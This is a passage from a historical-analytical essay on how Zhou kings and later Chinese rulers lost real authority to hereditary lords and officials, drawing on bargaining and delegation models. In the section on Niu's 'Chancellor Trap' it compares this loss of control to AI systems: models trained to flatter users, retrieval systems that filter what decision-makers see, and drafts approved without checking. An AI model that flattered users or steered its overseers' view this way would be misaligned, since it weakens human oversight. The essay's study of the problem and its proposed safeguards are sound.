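Here c is the damage the war would do to the king, measured in harvests, and δ is the value he puts on next year's harvest as a fraction of this year's. If δ is 0.95 and the lord's chance of winning is about to jump from 20% to 40%, the king should attack even if the damage equals five harvests, but if the chance is about to rise only to 21%, he should not attack even if the war would do him no damage.

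In this model, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if, as Fearon stresses, it never expects an attack. Neither man misunderstands the other, and the lord need not be wicked. The model leaves out that a hereditary lord might keep his word all his life but could not bind his grandson to it.

Fearon mentions that a rising ruler can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of his new strength. A Zhou lord might have given the king a share of every conquest. Tribute transferred a little of a lord's strength, but he kept the land and the soldiers.

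Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) finds the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict and states it more generally. Fighting breaks out when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would together save by not fighting. If war would destroy a fraction d of what they are dividing, and both sides are patient, the weaker side's chance of winning must rise by more than d/(1 − d) in one period for fighting to break out. If war would destroy a tenth, the threshold is about eleven percentage points.

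Powell describes a model, also by Fearon, in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of strength. Each concession makes the recipient stronger, and it then demands more. If power shifts slowly, with each concession changing the odds of victory only slightly, the declining state keeps giving way and the two never fight. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds a great deal.

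The kings' record looks more like this than like a preventive war. The lords' rise took generations, and when the kings did attack, the surviving accounts give status, slander and a disputed heir as the reasons. None describes a king trying to stop a lord from becoming too strong. The models assume that both sides know the odds, but a king who had trouble counting his own subjects may not have known them.

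Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state has an interest in peace, because peace gives it time to grow. They consider this incomplete, since Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they went to war in the 1930s and 1940s. Where this reasoning does apply, though, an ambitious lord and a loyal one would behave alike for a long time. Both would come to court and send tribute, so the king could learn little from several generations of good conduct about what a family would do once it no longer needed him.

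### The closing window: an invented example

A simple calculation shows how early a king would have had to act. The numbers are invented, because nobody can measure the strength of a Zhou state. Suppose a king starts with a strength of 100 and loses 0.3% a year, while a lord starts with 10 and gains 1.2% a year. Suppose also that the king can subdue the lord only if he is at least three times as strong, and that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined strength.

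| Year | King's strength | Lord's strength | King's advantage | Lord's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% |
| 40 | 88.7 | 16.1 | 5.5 to 1 | 15.4% |
| 80 | 78.6 | 26.0 | 3 to 1 | 24.8% |
| 120 | 69.7 | 41.8 | 1.7 to 1 | 37.5% |
| 154 | 63.0 | 62.8 | equal | 49.9% |

The king loses his threefold advantage after about 80 years, but the lord does not catch up with him until about year 154. For the 74 years in between, the king is still stronger but can no longer enforce his will. He might easily miss the start of this period, because in year 80 he has lost only about a fifth of his original strength and the lord still looks much weaker.

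Powell's condition suggests why the king would not have acted sooner. Suppose that each king reigns for 40 years and looks only one reign ahead, and that a war would destroy a tenth of what the two sides are dividing. A king then has a reason to fight if the lord's chance of winning will rise by more than eleven percentage points during his reign. It rises by about six points in the first reign, nine in the second and thirteen in the third, but by the third the threefold advantage has gone.

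The timing depends on the assumptions. If war destroyed only a twentieth, even the first king would have a reason to fight. If a twofold advantage were enough to subdue the lord, the king could do so for about 108 years. A sudden disaster would shorten that period. If the king lost 40% of his strength in year 50, much as King Zhao lost nearly half his armies, it would end that year.

A real king also had to think about the other lords. Suppose there are several, all the same size and growing at the same rate, and some join in when the king attacks one of them.

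| Who joins in | Approximate years before the king's side loses its threefold advantage |
|---|---|
| Two lords help the target | 7 |
| One lord helps the target | 34 |
| Nobody | 80 |
| One lord helps the king | 108 |
| Two lords help the king | 154 |

If three lords help the target, the king never has a threefold advantage, even in year 0. The other lords' choices therefore matter more than several decades of growth or decline. The Zhou record includes lords who took either side. The lord of Ji is supposed to have turned King Yi against Qi, while Shen and Zeng joined the attack on King You.

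This makes it risky for a king to use force in a cause that other lords dislike. When King Xuan attacked Lu, he could defeat Boyu and still end up weaker if lords who would once have marched with him now stayed home. It also gives the lords reason to watch for signs of royal weakness, since none would want to be the last to support a losing king.

If three lords side with the king, their combined strength meets the threefold requirement without his, so it doesn't matter how weak he has become. He can keep punishing disobedient lords indefinitely, but only when his allies agree.

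## How the king, and then the lords, kept the title and lost the power

The kings in Luoyi went on appointing lords, judging disputes and authorising wars. Few people denied their right to do so, but the kings needed the lords' troops to enforce their decisions. They still had what *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls *formal authority*, the right to decide, but they had lost much of their *real authority*, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over what it does, and the board may in turn follow the top executives.

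According to premise 5, the principal ends up with only formal authority. The *Zuozhuan* and Sima Qian's *Records* are detailed enough to trace this process event by event.

### The break with Zheng

Duke Zhuang of Zheng was the first lord to defeat a king after the move east. His state was one of the newest. King Xuan had granted it to his own younger brother, Duke Zhuang's grandfather, in 806 BC, as Henry (2025) recounts in *Tales from Zhèng and Chǔ*. Duke Zhuang's father helped King Ping settle at Luoyi, and both father and son served as leading officials at the royal court. Duke Zhuang therefore had an army of his own and some influence over the king's. In 722 BC Zheng used royal troops and troops from the nearby state of Guo to attack Wey in a dispute that had begun as a quarrel between the duke and his brother.

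According to the *Zuozhuan*, available on the Chinese Text Project, King Ping then began to favour the lord of Guo. When Duke Zhuang complained, the king denied it, and the two exchanged hostages as a guarantee. A royal prince went to Zheng, and the duke's heir to the capital. Rulers of separate states secured their treaties this way, but a king would not have needed to do so with an official he could safely dismiss.

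King Ping died in 720 BC, and the court prepared to give Guo the post after all. Zheng's troops cut the king's wheat at Wen, and in autumn they took the grain around the eastern capital. The compilers remark that hostages are useless without trust. That same year, the court sent a messenger to Lu to ask for contributions to the king's funeral.

King Ping's successor, King Huan, received Duke Zhuang coldly. In 712 BC he took four pieces of land from Zheng and gave it twelve others that he did not control. He had the formal authority to grant them, but Zheng would have to find its own way to take them. The *Zuozhuan* says he deserved to lose Zheng's loyalty for giving away what he could not hold.

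In 707 BC the king removed Duke Zhuang from his court office altogether, and the duke stopped attending court. The king marched on Zheng with troops from Chen, Cai and Wey. Chen's men broke first, the others followed, and an archer hit the king in the shoulder. Duke Zhuang forbade his men to pursue, saying he would not dare to humiliate the Son of Heaven, as the Zhou called their king. That night he sent Zhai Zu, the official who had led the grain raids, to ask after the king's health.

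The king succeeded in removing Duke Zhuang from office, because the work took place at court and the king could give it to someone else. But the duke kept Zheng, which had its own fields and soldiers.

### Protectors and hegemons

Later kings relied on lords even to stay on the throne. In 675 BC three nobles drove out King Hui and installed a prince named Tui. The king lived in Zheng until its ruler and the lord of Guo fought their way into the capital, killed Tui and restored him. Henry translates the story in *Tales from the Eastern Zhōu*. According to the *Zuozhuan*, the restored king gave land to both rescuers. A king who gave away land had less revenue for his own defence, so he was more likely to need rescuing again.

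In 667 BC King Hui recognised Duke Huan of Qi as the first hegemon and asked him to punish Wey for having supported Tui. The next spring Duke Huan defeated Wey's army, reproached Wey in the king's name, took a bribe for himself and went home. He had decided for himself how much punishment was enough.

Duke Huan was careful about appearances. In 651 BC a royal envoy excused him from bowing, but he insisted on doing so. *A Speechless Monarch* (Pines 2024) describes the hegemons as lords who tried to act as surrogates for the king and were strong enough to subdue many of the other lords, though far from all. They may not have held a defined office. *Evolution of the Ba "Hegemon" Theory* (Brooks 2010) notes that the institution is never mentioned in the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, Lu's own brief chronicle of these years, and appears only in the later *Zuozhuan*. The *Annals* do list the meetings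 and joint campaigns, so the leadership was real even if later writers made it into a neater theory.

The royal house gave up more for its next rescue. King Xiang was angry with Zheng for attacking a smaller state and detaining his envoy, so he sent troops from the Di, a northern people, to attack Zheng. He married a Di chieftain's daughter, then put her aside. The Di invaded with the help of the king's rivals at home, and he fled to Zheng.

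Duke Wen of Jin brought the king back in 635 BC, and the king rewarded him with four places near the capital. All four were among the twelve that King Huan had given to Zheng 77 years earlier. One of them, Yuan, refused to submit to Jin despite the king's grant, so Duke Wen besieged it. According to the *Zuozhuan*, which tells the story as a moral lesson, he had promised his men that the siege would last three days. He withdrew when the three days were up, although a spy had told him that the town was about to give in, and Yuan surrendered after he had gone a day's march.

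Duke Wen also asked for a royal privilege, which commentators usually take to be a tomb with a tunnel entrance. The king refused, saying, "This is the distinctive mark of a king," in the translation Pines uses. He added that the duke, whom he politely called his uncle, would surely hate to see two kings.

In 632 BC Jin defeated the southern state of Chu, and King Xiang appointed Jin's ruler, Duke Wen, overlord of the other lords. The king's gifts included a red bow with a hundred arrows and black bows with a thousand, the same number of arrows that King Kang had given Ze at Yi more than three centuries before. Later that year Duke Wen summoned the king to a meeting of the lords. The *Annals* omits the summons and records only that the king went hunting at Heyang. The *Zuozhuan* explains the wording by quoting Confucius, who said that a subject who summons his ruler sets an example nobody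 should teach.

By 589 BC the king had to be careful even when he complained. Jin had attacked Qi without permission and sent King Ding the captives. Accepting them would mean approving the war, but refusing might offend Jin, his protector. He told the envoy that ritual allowed such presentations only after authorised wars against foreign peoples, objected to the envoy's low rank, and asked mildly whether Qi had been beyond persuasion. Then he gave the envoy a lavish private feast, which he admitted also broke the rules. Pines finds the speech indistinguishable from those weak states made under pressure from strong ones.

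### What a bow to the king proved

In 627 BC an army from Qin passed the north gate of the royal capital on its way to attack Zheng by surprise. In the version Henry translates, the men took off their helmets and prostrated themselves towards the city. Zheng was ruled by the king's relatives, but there is no sign that anyone had asked his permission to attack it. Wangsun Man, the officer who watched them, predicted disaster because more than three hundred men jumped back into their chariots without dignity.

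Courtesies such as coming to court are weak evidence that the king controlled a lord, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 95% of the lords he controlled would come to court, along with 80% of those he did not. An observer who starts at 50% should raise his estimate that the king controls a lord only to 54% when that lord arrives. Giving up land on the king's order would be much stronger evidence. If 70% of controlled lords would do it but only 5% of the others, the estimate should rise to 93%. The surviving accounts contain many bows, but few cases where a strong lord gave up anything valuable because a king told him to.

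Duke Wen's tomb is a partial exception, because the king still had some real authority over matters like this. The duke commanded the strongest army in the north and could presumably have dug the tunnel anyway. But without the king's consent, a royal tomb would have made him look like a usurper.

Even a ruler who owed the king nothing cared about symbols of royal authority. Chu was an independent power that the Zhou had brought under their influence but never fully subdued, and its rulers had called themselves kings since 704 BC. Premise 1 was therefore false of Chu. In 606 BC its ruler, King Zhuang, reviewed his troops at the edge of the royal domain and asked Wangsun Man how heavy the nine royal cauldrons were. These bronze vessels stood for the right to rule, so the question suggested that he might be planning to take them.

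Wangsun Man answered that the cauldrons' weight depended on the virtue of whoever held them. He conceded that Zhou's virtue had decayed, but said Heaven had not changed its decree, so "the weight of the vessels may not yet be inquired about," in Henry's translation. In Sima Qian's version, King Zhuang boasts that the broken tips of Chu's weapons would be enough to cast nine cauldrons. Zhuang went home without Zhou's cauldrons, although the Zhou king's army could hardly have stopped him.

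### Why nobody replaced the king

The king's approval was most useful to people who had taken power by force. In 678 BC the head of a junior branch of Jin's ruling family killed the last lord of the senior branch and sent his treasures to the king, who recognised him as lord of Jin. Three noble families of Jin obtained the same recognition in 403 BC, about fifty years after they had divided most of the state among themselves. In 386 BC the lord of Wei, one of the three states they had formed, asked the king to recognise Tian He, who had pushed aside Qi's old ruling house, and the king agreed. These men already had land and soldiers, and royal approval gave them a rank that other rulers could accept.

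The king's weakness probably made his approval more attractive, since he could grant it without sending troops or insisting on reforms. Taking titles from a strong lord would have been much more dangerous, because he could have used them to build his own following.

Each lord also had reason to protect the king from the others. Sima Qian describes a debate in Qin in 316 BC over whether to attack the royal domain. The strategist Zhang Yi wanted to seize the king's cauldrons and give orders to everyone in his name. A general, Sima Cuo, replied that attacking the Son of Heaven would earn Qin a bad name without much profit. He warned that the court would give its cauldrons to Chu and some land to Wei, and Qin would face an alliance. Qin's ruler took Sima Cuo's advice and instead conquered Shu, in what is now Sichuan.

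Fear of a coalition may not fully explain why no state displaced the Zhou. The *Asian Review of Books*, reviewing Pines's *China's Aristocratic Age* (2026), reports that no major state of the Spring and Autumn period was quite strong enough to do so, and that none seems to have wanted to. Many of the nobles' claims to rank depended on the order that the king headed. It is hard to tell from the sources whether a lord respected the throne or was waiting for a better chance.

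The arrangement weakened once lords began calling themselves kings. The ruler of Wei did so in 344 BC, and ten years later he and the ruler of Qi recognised each other's royal titles. Other states followed within about a decade. Once rulers could get recognition from one another, they needed the king at Luoyi much less.

By then the king had lost even his own domain to hereditary delegates. In the later fifth century BC, King Kao had given a brother land inside the domain, and the brother's family later split into two houses, West Zhou and East Zhou. King Nan, the last king, lived in West Zhou's territory. In 256 BC West Zhou's ruler joined an alliance against Qin, and Qin attacked him and forced him to surrender 36 towns and 30,000 people. King Nan died soon afterwards and had no successor.

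Premise 5 held for more than four centuries, but it depended on a balance between rival states. The king could keep his title without power as long as several strong states each preferred him to the alternative. The king lost his title too once Qin no longer had to fear the other states.

### The same loss inside the states

Meanwhile, the lords had also been granting land to brothers, sons and favoured nobles, who served them as ministers and passed the land to their heirs. Several lords then lost power much as the king had.

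| State | Delegate | Independent base | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng | Duan, the duke's younger brother | The city of Jing and several border towns | The duke drove him out in 722 BC |
| Jin | The Quwo branch of the ruling family | Quwo, a city larger than Jin's capital | It replaced the senior branch after 67 years |
| Jin | The Han, Zhao and Wei families | Hereditary lands and troops | They divided the state; the king recognised them in 403 BC |
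| Qi | The Tian family | Estates and popular support | The king recognised Tian He as lord in 386 BC |
| Lu | Three families descended from Duke Huan of Lu | Shares of the duke's army and its revenue | They ruled for generations, but the dukes kept their title |

Duke Zhuang of Zheng, whose men had wounded the king, dealt successfully with a delegate in his own family. At their mother's request, he gave his brother Duan the city of Jing. Zhai Zu warned that Jing's walls broke the old kings' rule, which limited the walls of the largest secondary city to a third the size of the capital's. The rule in effect limits how far premise 2 can apply. The duke chose to wait while Duan took over towns on the western and northern borders and collected troops and chariots. When the duke finally sent two hundred chariots against Jing, its people turned on Duan, and he fled.

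The duke's patience may have been a trap. The *Zuozhuan* blames him for failing to correct his brother and hints that he wanted the outcome. He was also gambling on Duan's unpopularity, and a ruler of Jin lost a similar gamble. In 745 BC that ruler gave his uncle the city of Quwo, which was larger than the capital, and according to Sima Qian the uncle was popular there. Over the next 67 years the uncle's family and its supporters killed five rulers of Jin. King Huan affected the war by first sending troops to help Quwo and later ordering Guo to attack it, but he could not settle the conflict.

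The new rulers of Jin came from a junior branch of the ruling family, so they knew how dangerous such a branch could be. Duke Xian, who came to power in 676 BC, killed many of his male relatives. After a later succession crisis, Jin's nobles swore not to keep rulers' sons in the state. This dealt with the threat from the family, but the dukes now had to give commands and land to ministers from other families, and those grants became hereditary too.

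*Duke Xuan Year 2*, in the Chinese Text Project's text, records that the minister Zhao Dun killed his ruler, Duke Ling, in 607 BC. According to the *Zuozhuan*, Zhao Dun's kinsman Zhao Chuan killed the duke, but the court scribe blamed Zhao Dun because he had neither left the state nor punished Zhao Chuan. Zhao Dun remained in office and sent Zhao Chuan to fetch the next duke. In 453 BC the Han, Zhao and Wei families destroyed their last serious rival. Sima Qian reports that a later duke was so afraid of the three families that he did homage to them. He had only two cities left, including Quwo.

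In Qi, the Tian family is said to have won its following by lending grain. In the *Zuozhuan*, the Qi statesman Yan Ying explains in 539 BC that the family lent with its own large measure and accepted repayment in the smaller public one, while the duke took two-thirds of what people produced. Yan Ying expected the family to take over the state. The compilers probably wrote after the Tian had gained control, so the forecast deserves little credit, but the grain loans are a believable way to win followers who owed the duke nothing. The family killed one duke in 481 BC. About ninety years later, it moved the last one to the coast and left him a single town so that he could continue his ancestors' sacrifices.

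The dukes of Lu lost their army through two reorganisations. In 562 BC the three families formed three armies and took one each. The Chinese Text Project's *Duke Zhao Year 5* records that Lu abolished the middle army in 537 BC. The *Zuozhuan* adds that the families then divided the forces into four parts. The Ji family took two, the others took one each, and all three passed on some of the revenue to the duke. When Duke Zhao attacked the Ji family in 517 BC, the other two families came to its aid, and the duke died in exile. Later dukes seem to have recovered some power towards the end of the fifth century BC.

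In 505 BC the Ji family's own steward, Yang Hu, imprisoned the head of the family and ran Lu for about three years before his enemies drove him out. The same problem can recur at each layer of delegation, which could also matter where AI agents direct other AI agents.

Confucius, who was born in Lu and lived through Yang Hu's rise, described these layers in *Analects* 16.2. He taught that when the world is in good order, the king decides on rites, music and wars. When the lords decide instead, they rarely keep that power beyond ten generations. Ministers who take it rarely keep it beyond five, and ministers' retainers rarely beyond three.

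The passage is a moral judgment about usurpers, and its generation counts fit the history poorly. Yang Hu lasted three years, not three generations. The Tian family held Qi for about ten generations after the murder of 481 BC, twice the limit of five for ministers. Confucius may have been thinking mainly of Lu, his own state, because in the next saying, 16.3, he counts five generations since its dukes lost control of revenue and four since government passed to the ministers. The passage does capture how a delegate who seizes power also teaches his own subordinates to do it.

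### Officials who had no land

A ruler can also lose real authority to an official who has no territory and depends on the ruler for his post. Aghion and Tirole's model fits this case better than that of the lords. In the model, the principal can always overrule the delegate but often chooses not to, because the delegate knows more. King Huan tried to overrule Zheng and could not.

Suppose a ruler studies a question well enough to pick her own best option with probability *E*. If she does not, the official has found his own favourite with probability *e*, and she approves it. Her best option is worth *B* to her, and his is worth *αB* on average, where *α* measures how far their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of her study, she can expect

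EB + (1 − E)eαB

The official has real authority in the second part, which covers (1 − *E*)*e* of all decisions. Let *e* be 0.8 and *α* be 0.7. A ruler who masters 90% of her business leaves 8% of decisions to him. If the workload grows until she masters only 20%, he effectively makes 64% of decisions, though her legal powers are the same. She is still better off signing what she has not studied, which gives her 0.65*B* on average, than rejecting all of it, which would give her 0.2*B*.

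The ruler also has reason to accept some loss of control because an official who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good options, so checking everything may get her poorer proposals. The calculation assumes that the official's favourite option is at least somewhat good for her. If it were harmful, she should not sign papers unread.

Niu calls this loss of control the "Chancellor Trap" and takes its three main cases from imperial China. In the first, at the court of Qin's Second Emperor in 207 BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet, and Zhao Gao later used the law against those who had called it a deer. Everyone learned that correcting him was dangerous, so the emperor could no longer find out what his officials knew.

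In the second case, after the An Lushan rebellion of the 750s, Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy could. They used palace eunuchs as messengers, and the eunuchs came to decide which papers the emperor saw first. Niu gives the example of a famine report that reaches the emperor after he has approved a campaign. Nobody has falsified anything, but he has made the decision without taking the famine into account.

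The third case began with a ruler who was trying to keep power. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 and took over its work. The work was too much for one person, so secretaries began attaching a draft reply to each document. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write his own reply. Approving a draft was much quicker than going through the matter again, so the draft usually became the decision.

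These officials depended on the throne in a way that Zheng and Jin did not. For years a later Ming emperor, Wanli, left many papers unanswered, and his secretaries could not fill vacant posts without him. When another emperor turned against the powerful eunuch Wei Zhongxian in 1627, Wei lost everything within months, whereas King Xuan had needed an army to remove the lord of Lu.

The Tang case is a less pure example of power gained through information than Niu's account suggests, because the eunuchs also came to command the palace army. This gave them an independent base in addition to their control of the paperwork. When Emperor Wenzong plotted to destroy them in 835, they slaughtered his allies and kept him under their control. An official who starts with information alone can use it to acquire force, and the ruler then needs more than better information to remove him.

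Niu matches each case to a feature of current AI systems. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a model for agreeing with the user. Niu's frightened officials correspond to the model, and Zhao Gao corresponds to the scoring system, although nobody designed that system to usurp anything. Systems that search documents before answering control what the user sees, as the Tang eunuchs did for the emperor. A fluent draft is also easier to approve than to check. Niu's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented.

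Niu argues more broadly that AI decision support can make failures less visible to the public even when it does not make them rarer. Staff may correct errors internally or hide them, and outsiders see a clean record either way. Niu tested part of this claim on ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, using a public database of AI incidents and a United Nations index of online government services.

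A rise of 0.1 on that index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident in the country the following year. The result is based on 80 observations and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A second method gives a result that is significant at the 5% level, but only by dropping the four countries whose outcome never changed. The index had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person.

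These data bear only indirectly on the claim. The index measures online public services rather than officials' use of AI, and it appears only every two years, so the yearly figures contain less information than their number suggests. The database relies largely on press reports. Niu accepts that countries with better administration may simply have fewer failures.

Niu answers that objection with two scandals in highly digitised states. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system claimed that welfare recipients owed money and left them to disprove it. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm that treated dual nationality as a warning sign of benefit fraud. In both countries the harm accumulated for years before official inquiries exposed it. The cases prove that a system with no reported problems can be failing seriously, but not how often this happens, because a search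 for scandals would miss the systems that worked.

Niu proposes keeping the person who signs in control by having AI systems log the documents they retrieved and left out, and by requiring a delay or a written reason for high-stakes approvals. A separate safety team should be able to block a system's release, and each important recommendation should come with a case against it. All of this takes time, which is usually what the organisation was trying to save. These measures would help a ruler who signs without knowing what he has approved, but King Huan knew what Zheng was doing and couldn't stop it because Duke Zhuang had the better army.

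## Revocable office as the alternative to the hereditary grant

Zhou rulers had at least one rule that could stop a delegate from outgrowing them, a limit on city walls. Zhai Zu cited it when he warned the duke of Zheng about Duan's city, Jing. In the Chinese Text Project's text of the *Zuozhuan*, the largest secondary cities could be at most a third the size of the capital, middling ones a fifth, and small ones a ninth.

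City walls were a sensible thing to measure because nobody could build one in secret. But Duke Zhuang, who had to enforce the limits in Zheng, had broken them himself. He had refused his mother's first request, for the town of Zhi, because it was a natural stronghold, but he agreed to her request for Jing. When Zhai Zu objected, the duke replied that his mother wanted it, so he could not avoid the trouble. The king, whose ancestors had supposedly made the rule, was in no position to inspect the lords' cities.

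Because the rule limited each city separately, a noble with four cities, each a third the size of the capital, could have obeyed it and still held more in total than the ruler's own city.

### Districts on loan

Rulers could also avoid the problem by not giving districts away. In a county (*xian*), an appointed official collected the taxes and led the local troops, but both belonged to the ruler, who could dismiss the official. An AI agent's permissions look more like this than like a lordship, at least formally. *State Formation and Bureaucratization* (Chen, 2024) uses a Chinese survey of early administrative geography to trace how the county spread. The table shows the new counties that historians can roughly date.

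| Period (BC) | Jin and the three states that replaced it | Chu | Qin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 772–674 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 673–577 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 576–481 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| 480–395 | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| 394–308 | 26 | 3 | 23 |
| 307–222 | 37 | 3 | 39 |

These figures are far from complete. Another 123 Qin counties have no known date, and Chen gives a total of 49 for Jin by 532 BC, well above the number in the table.

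In 635 BC King Xiang permanently gave some of his land to Duke Wen of Jin. That same year the duke founded eight of Jin's early counties there, which he lent to officials and could take back.

Counties did not save the dukes of Jin, however. In 514 BC six of the state's great families destroyed two others and turned their lands into ten counties with appointed officials. But for about a century, as Chen notes, a group of noble families took turns as Jin's real rulers. The power to dismiss an official protects whoever actually uses it, and the dukes of Jin no longer did.

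Qin applied the system more thoroughly. It had lost land west of the Yellow River to the state of Wei, and its young ruler, Duke Xiao, advertised for advisers who could make it strong again. Shang Yang answered the call and began his reforms in 359 BC. According to Haiwen Zhou's *The Reforms of Shang Yang* (2024), Shang Yang merged small towns and villages into counties across the state. Nobles now had to win military distinction to get important posts. They could still draw revenue from land, but they did not command the troops there.

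Haiwen Zhou contrasts this with Jin, which rewarded its successful generals with land that their sons could inherit and left soldiers under the ministers' control. Each victory therefore made the ministers' families stronger. Shang Yang also received land as a reward, but unlike Jin's ministers, he had no army there to protect him when Duke Xiao died in 338 BC and the next ruler turned against him. The new ruler had him killed but kept his reforms.

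Rulers could replace hereditary grants with revocable offices only when they had people to appoint and nobles too weak to object. In *War and Bureaucratization in Qin China*, Kiser and Cai (2003) compare Qin with other states and empires and conclude that its nobility was exceptionally weak after an unusually long period of severe warfare. The wars had also produced roads and disciplined, trained personnel. Of the 57 county administrators in Jin and Chu whose family background Chen identified, about 40% came from minor noble families or were not nobles at all. Such men had few other prospects, so they were more likely to accept a post that the ruler could take back. An early Zhou king, who had brothers and cousins to reward, probably had far fewer such candidates.

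### Why a ruler might still prefer a lord

Jin and Chu kept granting hereditary fiefs after they invented the county. Chen explains this with a model of one ruler, one delegate and one district, in which fiefs and counties suit different wars.

The district produces revenue *t*. A fief holder keeps all of it, while a county official receives only a share, λ*t*, and the ruler takes the rest. The ruler also gets a separate benefit, α, from holding the place at all, because it might contain a mine or guard a river crossing. Then an enemy of strength *mₑ* attacks. The delegate decides how much to invest in the defence, *m*, and holds the district with probability

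m / (m + mₑ)

If he loses, he dies, and the ruler gets nothing from the district. The fief holder weighs the revenue he would save against what the defence costs him, so he chooses *m* to maximise

t × m / (m + mₑ) − m

The best choice is *m* = √(*t* × *mₑ*) − *mₑ*. An official makes the same calculation with λ*t* in place of *t*. (The published equation for the official has *t*, evidently a misprint, since Chen's results only follow with λ*t*.)

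To illustrate the effect on the ruler, suppose the revenue is 100, the official's share is a quarter of it, and the ruler's separate benefit is 100. Suppose also that a delegate who surrenders or loses his post has nothing to fall back on.

| Enemy's strength | Delegate | Invests | Chance of holding the district | Ruler's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fief holder | 9 | 90% | 90 |
| 1 | Official | 4 | 80% | 140 |
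| 9 | Fief holder | 21 | 70% | 70 |
| 9 | Official | 6 | 40% | 70 |
| 16 | Fief holder | 24 | 60% | 60 |
| 16 | Official | 4 | 20% | 35 |

Against the weakest enemy, the official defends the district almost as well as a lord would, and the ruler also collects 75 in revenue if the defense succeeds. The ruler should therefore choose a county. Against an enemy of strength 16, the official has only his 25 to protect, so he invests little and usually loses. The ruler then does better to give up the revenue and grant the district to a lord, who will fight for it. The two choices are equally good for the ruler at strength 9. At strength 25 or more, the official does not fight at all.

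The advantage reverses when the ruler wants to attack someone else. Chen assumes that the ruler would lose too much by removing a fief holder who stays at home, so the fief holder keeps his revenue, while an official who refuses to march loses his post. Under either arrangement in the model, a delegate who helps to win receives the share λ of what the army captures.

With the same numbers and an enemy of strength 16, the fief holder will join only if the prize is worth at least 384, nearly four times his district's revenue. The official will join even if there is no prize, since refusing would leave him with nothing. If he could earn 9 in another occupation, he would join only for a prize of at least 96. Rulers who meant to conquer their neighbours therefore had a strong reason to prefer officials.

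The model helps explain the early Zhou grants, since the first lords held land among people the dynasty had just defeated. But it ends after one war, so the delegate never grows stronger and has no heirs. It therefore leaves out premise 2 and most of what went wrong for the kings. Against the enemy of strength 16, the ruler gains 25 by choosing a lord. If he expects the lord's descendants to leave his own descendants worse off by more than 25, and he cares about them as much as himself, he should send an official even to a dangerous border.

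### Counties and fiefs in Jin and Chu

Chen tested the model on 95 districts created between 772 and 496 BC by Jin and Chu, the only two states with usable records of both counties and fiefs. According to Chen's *Appendix for "State Formation and Bureaucratization"*, 78% of the 37 fiefs lay on a border, compared with 52% of the 58 counties. The appendix also shows that 54% of the fiefs had a strong neighbour, meaning another major power or a people outside the Zhou system, compared with 16% of the counties.

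Chen then controlled for differences between the two states and, in some versions of the analysis, for terrain, crops and period. Border districts were still about 25 to 30 percentage points more likely to be fiefs than inland ones, and districts with strong neighbours about 40 points more likely. Weak neighbours made no clear difference. Distance from the capital did not explain the pattern either, although one might expect rulers to rely on lords where officials were hard to supervise.

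To test the prediction about attacks, Chen counted the wars that each state started near each of its districts. When a district became a county, attacks between 51 and 150 miles away rose by about 0.29 a decade, or roughly 25% of the average. Attacks within 50 miles did not change noticeably. This evidence is indirect because the records rarely show which districts sent troops. A state might also have founded counties where it already planned to expand.

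Individual cases fit the explanation better. A king of Chu executed a county official who had fled from a battle. Armies from several Chu counties appear repeatedly in accounts of the state's campaigns, but troops from its fiefs rarely appear after the early Spring and Autumn period.

Both states were large and successful, so their experience may not apply to weaker ones. Their rulers may also have had less choice than the model assumes. Five of the fiefs in Chen's appendix went to dukes' sons and exiled foreign princes, and top ministers or their sons received 14 of the other 32. Chen thinks such men very likely used their positions to force the ruler to make grants. Their fiefs were not in safer places than those of other recipients, which suggests the ruler could still decide where a fief would be. Even so, a ruler who cannot refuse his ministers a fief has already lost some of the freedom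 that premise 4 is about.

Haiwen Zhou's model predicts the opposite, that rulers under greater threat will create more counties. In this model the ruler also has to worry about rebellion at home. A threatened ruler must reward successful soldiers generously, and counties prevent them from turning their rewards into family power. Qin, which reformed after losing territory, fits this account. Zheng and Song fit Chen's, since both lived under constant threat from larger neighbours and founded only one county each. The two models may describe different decisions. A ruler could put most of his state under officials to survive a long struggle and still leave the most exposed border districts to lords.

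### Li Si and the first empire

After Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BC, its ruler took the title of emperor and had to decide how to govern the whole country. Wang (2008), in *「士人入仕」的再詮釋*, identifies the debate at the Qin court that year as the first open dispute over whether to rule through enfeoffment or counties.

According to Sima Qian, the chancellor Wang Wan wanted to make the emperor's sons kings of Yan, Qi and Chu because those regions were too far away to hold otherwise. The Zhou founders had faced the same difficulty and had enfeoffed many relatives. Li Si, then the empire's chief legal official, objected that the descendants of those relatives grew estranged and attacked one another like enemies, and the king could not stop them. He proposed giving the emperor's sons a generous income from tax revenue instead, without the command that came with a fief, and argued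 that this would make them easy to control.

The emperor agreed with him. As Puett recounts in *The Creation of Empire*, Qin divided all its lands into commanderies, large districts under the court's direct control, with counties below them. The historian Michael Loewe notes that commandery governors served for short periods and could lose their posts for failure or crime. The traditional count is 36 commanderies, though there may have been as many as 46. Lower officials had to send statistics to their superiors, who assessed them every year.

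The empire collapsed within 15 years. Conscripts rebelled in 209 BC, other revolts followed, and the old states reappeared. Supporters of enfeoffment later argued that the emperor had left himself without relatives in the provinces who could rescue him. Other writers blamed heavy levies and cruel punishments, which might have caused revolts under any system.

The cruelty was partly connected to the system, though. Kiser and Cai attribute Qin's harsh penalties partly to its difficulty in monitoring officials, which also led it to create duplicate posts. An official on a short appointment had less reason to look after land than a lord whose son would inherit it, so the court tried to frighten him into doing his job.

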